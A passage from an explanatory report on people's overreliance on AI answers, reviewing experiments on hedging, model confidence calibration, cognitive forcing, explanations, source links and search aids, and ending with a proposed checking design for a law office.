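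This was a simulation, because nobody used a chatbot whose wording always matched its internal probability. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. When they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than with ordinary explanations.

Readers who judged the model's answers more accurately did not give more accurate answers themselves. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve participants' accuracy, because people who correctly doubt an answer still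 have to find the right one, and these participants had only their own knowledge to rely on.

### Hedged medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of these answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than plain ones.

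| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| Said they searched the internet | 93% | 19% | 23% | 27% |
| Right overall | 74% | 64% | 68% | 73% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 40% | 48% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People accepted the AI's wrong answers 67 per cent of the time when it answered plainly and 52 per cent when it used first-person hedges. But people without AI gave the same wrong answers 35 per cent of the time, so the hedges prevented a little under half of the extra errors that came with the AI's wrong answers.

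The impersonal hedges had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy compared with plain answers. The differences between the two hedged groups on these measures could also be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that first-person hedges work better.

People who saw first-person hedges still did no better than people who had no AI, but this AI was right only half of the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, it would have to be right about 75 per cent of the time for plain answers to be more useful than no AI, but only about 58 per cent of the time with first-person hedges.

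Hedges placed at random probably helped by prompting people to check, which often exposed a mistake because so many answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34 per cent of the hedged answers and 23 per cent of the others. In a 2025 pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, the words "I'm not sure" raised the share of answers whose sources people opened from 30 to 70 per cent, but the pilot had only six participants.

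A larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions from the collection Kim and colleagues had used, and half of the AI's answers were again wrong. Some participants saw uncertainty scores instead of hedges, either for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word, while a control group saw no scores. None of the scores reliably improved participants' accuracy. The scores for each word, shown as red shading, made people agree with the AI more. The scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because the scores themselves felt like a check.

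The study tested displays instead of hedges, so it isn't a direct replication. Each kind of score had its own graphic design, which may explain some of the differences. The scores came from ordinary methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Colour-coded warnings had helped the people choosing SUVs, but those people could get the right figure just by asking again.

### Hedges based on the model's own doubt

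*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares hedging every incorrect response and no others with hedging based on a model's own uncertainty. With the first method, people's acceptance of incorrect responses fell from 59 to 34 per cent, and their acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly.

No developer can place hedges that well, because that would require knowing in advance which responses were wrong. In another condition, the researchers therefore hedged the 42 responses where the model's uncertainty was highest, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were right. Acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 57 to 41 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance, while acceptance of the right ones fell from 87 to 49 per cent. A person who saw all 42 would accept about five fewer wrong responses and about five fewer right ones. People also accepted 62 per cent of the unhedged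 wrong responses, up from 56 per cent, perhaps because they found the lack of a hedge reassuring.

Hedges therefore have to be accurate as well as noticeable. The harm from hedging a correct answer depends on what people do next. If they check a reliable source, they lose only a little time, but if they reject the answer, they miss out on good advice.

### How well current models judge themselves

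Models still tend to be overconfident. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models use little hedging language because they tend towards helpful and decisive answers. It also cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 per cent however good or bad their explanations were.

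A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. To judge such a model, we need to know both how often it declines and how often it is wrong when it does answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, from 2025, declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions, but 54 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong. On that test, a user could not safely assume that the model answered only when it knew.

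Models may also fail to abstain when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested this by removing the right answer from medical multiple-choice questions and adding an option to abstain. The models remained highly confident and often chose a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom but forgets to mention a medicine they take may create a similar problem.

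Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. If the chatbot that answered questions on cooking and tenancy law had given every answer a confidence of 95 per cent, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but 15 points too confident on tenancy law.

### Hedging everything or nothing

If a developer made a chatbot hedge every answer to avoid the problem, the hedges wouldn't show users which answers were more likely to be wrong. Suppose the woman with the $50 hotel bookings uses a chatbot that gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. As before, each check costs $2.50 of her time and catches a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. If the chatbot hedges 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones, she can check only those 20.

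| What she checks | Cost of checking | Errors that remain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10 | $500 |
| Only the 20 hedged answers | $50 | 3.6 | $230 |
| Every answer | $250 | 2 | $350 |

If the chatbot hedges all 100 answers, she has to check everything or ignore the hedges, and either is worse for her than selective hedging. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it appears whether or not the answer is right. Selective hedges could also save effort for people who check too much. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some participants who checked every answer wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot.

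Even a well-placed hedge has to convey the right amount of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent with "I'm pretty confident it's". Readers evidently distinguish between the last two, though a developer might treat them as synonyms. The figures are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences between phrases may mean little.

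Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people's willingness to use the system averaged 3.25 out of 5 with plain answers, 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. A company that chose its wording by what users liked would therefore reject first-person hedges, the only version that significantly improved users' accuracy.

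That AI hedged half of its answers. People might mind hedging less from a more accurate AI that hedged only a few. They might even prefer a chatbot whose confidence they could rely on, but to recognize one they would have to find out which of its answers were wrong, and users discover few errors. If they instead switch to a rival that is wrong just as often but never hedges, they will probably accept more wrong answers than before.

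## Interface designs that get people to check

A hedge in an AI's answer helps only if the reader acts on it. Designers can make that more likely by getting people to think before they see the answer, making mistakes easier to see, or making checking quicker. All of these methods have drawbacks. They usually slow users down or annoy them, and some make people reject good advice along with bad.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

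A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people before they can accept an answer automatically. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was right 75 per cent of the time. It made mistakes when it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

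Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | With forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
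| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by a quarter, but on questions the AI got wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the complete swap, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because forcing also made people miss some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and 67 per cent with forcing. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so this small loss offset most of the gain when it was wrong. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

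Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing cut overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which could be chance. But only the first group disliked forcing. With forcing, they trusted the system less and rated their willingness to use it often at 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75 without.

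The researchers worry that forcing widens the gap between the two groups. It may, but drops of 20 and 13 points aren't clearly different. The second group also got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (26 per cent, up from 9). In ordinary use, where people choose what to ask, those who enjoy thinking may need forcing less. In a learning task described in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), each extra point on the need-for-cognition scale roughly halved the odds that someone got the answer from the AI instead of working it out.

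Forcing has also failed elsewhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

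### Explanations that expose a mistake

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether 8,633 is prime, and it answers no, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. She can check that with one multiplication, which is much less work than finding the factors herself. If the chatbot had wrongly given the same factors for 8,629, she could have rejected the answer at a glance, because 89 × 97 has to end in 3.

Now suppose the chatbot answers that 8,629 is prime because no smaller prime divides it. To check this, she has to try dividing by 24 primes, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The explanation doesn't make checking easier, but it may make the answer more convincing. The written directions in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues probably failed for the same reason.

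People can also find an AI easier to understand without getting better at catching its errors. In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared unexplained advice with advice that highlighted the features behind the AI's decision, showed similar examples, or did both. None of these explanations made people better at judging when to rely on the AI. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice.

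In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that people could follow but not easily check. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

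| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their results support this only for the one-sided arguments, which led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47 per cent) and lowest in the group that saw arguments for and against (41 per cent).

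Showing people arguments for and against an AI's answer is promising, but the evidence is weak. Each figure in the table comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance. A second model wrote both sides, and its objections could lack substance. In the paper's example, the answer is correct, and the case against it only lists mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result. A reader who knows some mathematics might notice that it identifies no actual mistake, but others might see only that there are arguments on both sides.

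### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources together. (Three of them also worked on the experiment with hedged medical answers.) They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, chosen because most people in a pilot got them wrong. One was whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta, whose text came mostly from GPT-4o, got half of the questions wrong.

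| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Links alone gave the best overall result, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, adding an explanation to the links would raise accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Most current chatbots are right more often than that on ordinary questions. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding wrong answers might still prefer links alone.

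Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 70 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83 per cent of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. The contradictions arose by accident in just three questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of that gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions.

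### Making the check cheaper

A link saves people the trouble of finding a source, but they still have to open it and read. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Those who clicked spent about a minute longer on each question. When Theta was wrong, they got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but ignored them. People who clicked still usually got these questions wrong, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

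People may open sources even less often when nobody is watching. In a preliminary study, 16 participants talked researchers through what they were doing and opened sources 64 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, which ran online, participants opened them 26 per cent of the time.

Designers can go further and put the evidence on the screen, or start the search for the user. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with 560 people. Each participant rated the accuracy of nine AI answers to everyday questions. Three answers were correct, three included a small made-up claim and three a large one. For example, one correct answer stated that swallowed gum passes through the body. The version with a small made-up claim added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the version with a large one stated that gum wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable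 laughter.

One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third got a search box with the question already typed in, and had to run the search and upload a picture of the results.

| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | Correct answers | Small inventions | Large inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
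| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results and people's own searches both made them more doubtful of invented content, but only their own searches also made them more confident in correct answers. People rated correct answers 0.32 points higher than small inventions without results, 0.62 points higher with fixed results and 0.74 points higher with their own searches, so either kind of search roughly doubled their ability to tell the two apart. But even after searching, people rated the small inventions above the middle of the scale.

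The search results contained a correct answer about 91 per cent of the time. Searching helped much less in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, who chose questions on which online sources conflict. Like Liao and Sundar, who made their verification button compulsory, Nahar and colleagues gave the third group no choice about checking. Their experiment therefore measured how searching affects people, not how many would choose to search.

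The search results also lowered people's overall rating of the AI, from 3.55 out of 5 to about 3.3 in both search groups. The lower rating was more accurate, since two-thirds of the AI's answers contained made-up information, but a company might hesitate to add a feature that makes its product look worse.

### Whether good advice survives

A design that only makes people suspicious will reduce overreliance and increase underreliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested for this in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* by comparing three designs in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had chosen the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

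One group saw the model's advice with nothing added. A second saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with words in red or pink where the model had been uncertain. A fourth saw the reasoning without its conclusion, so they had to work out what the model was recommending.

| LSAT questions | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
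| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Conclusion left out | 37% | 42% |

These figures cover only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, including cases where both were wrong, which RSR excludes. Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance, and so did leaving out the conclusion. Both also seem to have increased underreliance, but those increases could be due to chance. No design significantly changed how many questions people finally got right.

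In the bean-jar task, people who had to do the last step of the calculation themselves moved towards bad advice 57 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for people who saw the plain version. But they also ignored good advice more often, 33 per cent of the time compared with 9. Some probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the plain version.

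This kind of trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose people disagree with an AI 100 times and the AI is right in 80 of those cases. Going by the LSAT figures, highlighting would stop them from following about four wrong answers but make them reject about eleven more right ones.

The reminder is the only design that seems to have reduced both mistakes, and it is also the easiest to implement. But the improvement appeared only on the LSAT, and it was the only significant result among the twelve tests that Bo and colleagues ran on their overall measure of appropriate reliance. The disclaimer about sunscreen advice made no difference in the experiment by Greussing and colleagues. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop paying attention to a message that never changes.

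### A design for a law office

Nahar and colleagues recommend making users in fields such as healthcare and law run their own searches, but they did not test this in either field. The arrangement below is therefore a proposal, and its numbers are invented. Suppose four lawyers use a chatbot for about 300 pieces of work a week.

| Output | Per week | What the lawyer does | Extra minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
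| Advice on whether to sue or settle | 12 | Writes down a view before seeing the AI's | 10 |
| Summaries of long documents | 18 | Lists the facts that matter and looks for them before reading the summary | 15 |
| Citations, quotations and deadlines | 90 | Opens the source and finds the passage | 3 |
| Letters to arrange meetings, reformatted text | 180 | Reads and sends as usual | 0 |

The lawyer needs to make an independent first judgment about whether to settle, because no document contains the answer and the lawyer has the training to form a view. Two sentences are enough, and the chatbot can then give its own view, with arguments for and against. Restricting this step to a few important decisions follows Buçinca and colleagues' advice and gives lawyers less reason to resent it.

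Summaries need a first judgment for a different reason, which is to catch omissions. A lawyer who checks every statement in a summary against the document will find invented statements but not what the summary left out. To notice what is missing, she has to know what she is looking for before she reads the summary.

Asking lawyers for a first judgment would be useless for citations, since nobody can tell by thinking about it whether a case exists. Checking the source is quick and conclusive. Suppose one citation in 200 is false, a check catches 95 per cent of false ones, and each one that reaches a court costs the firm £5,000. A check then saves about £24 on average, and if it takes three minutes of a lawyer's time at £200 an hour, it costs £10. The interface should link each citation to the court's judgment in a legal database, not to another AI's account of it, and should put the link above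 the chatbot's explanation, as Kim and colleagues suggest. The lawyer should then have to paste in the sentence that supports the point, because ticking a box would soon become a reflex, as approving requests did for Claude Code's users.

The routine letters can go out unchecked because a mistake costs little and the recipient will probably notice it. If one in 100 contains an error that costs £10 to put right, checking a letter is worth about 10 pence. A letter that mentions a court deadline should be checked, as the citations are, even if it looks routine.

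The checks take 11 hours a week, or less than three per lawyer. The partners have to allow for those hours when they set workloads, or the lawyers will end up signing what they have no time to read, as the council's caseworkers did.

To find out whether the design works, the office could introduce it for half of its cases, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Five measurements would show most of what the partners need to know:

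- **Planted errors.** A colleague inserts false citations and wrong dates into drafts, records how many the lawyers catch, and removes the rest before anything leaves the office. She also deletes important facts from some summaries, because lawyers may catch inventions and miss omissions.
- **Good work rejected.** The same colleague counts the correct outputs that lawyers discard or rewrite without need.
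- **First and final views.** A senior lawyer who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides which view was better. With the written first views, this gives the office its RAIR and RSR.
- **Time.** If a three-minute check shrinks to 20 seconds over several months and catches fewer errors, the lawyers have stopped reading.
- **Errors found later** by a court, a client or the other side.

A single office will have limited data to learn from. To show reliably that the design had cut the share of planted errors that lawyers miss from 40 to 20 per cent, the office would need to plant about 80 errors in each half of its cases, or about one for every 30 citations, quotations and deadlines over a year. Its estimate of the RSR will be even less precise. If the lawyer is right and the AI wrong in 30 cases a year, a measured RSR of 0.6 could mean a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

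Planted errors may also help keep the lawyers alert, because their checks will find errors more often than if the chatbot's own mistakes were the only ones there. An office that stopped planting errors after a successful trial could therefore lose some of the benefit it had measured.
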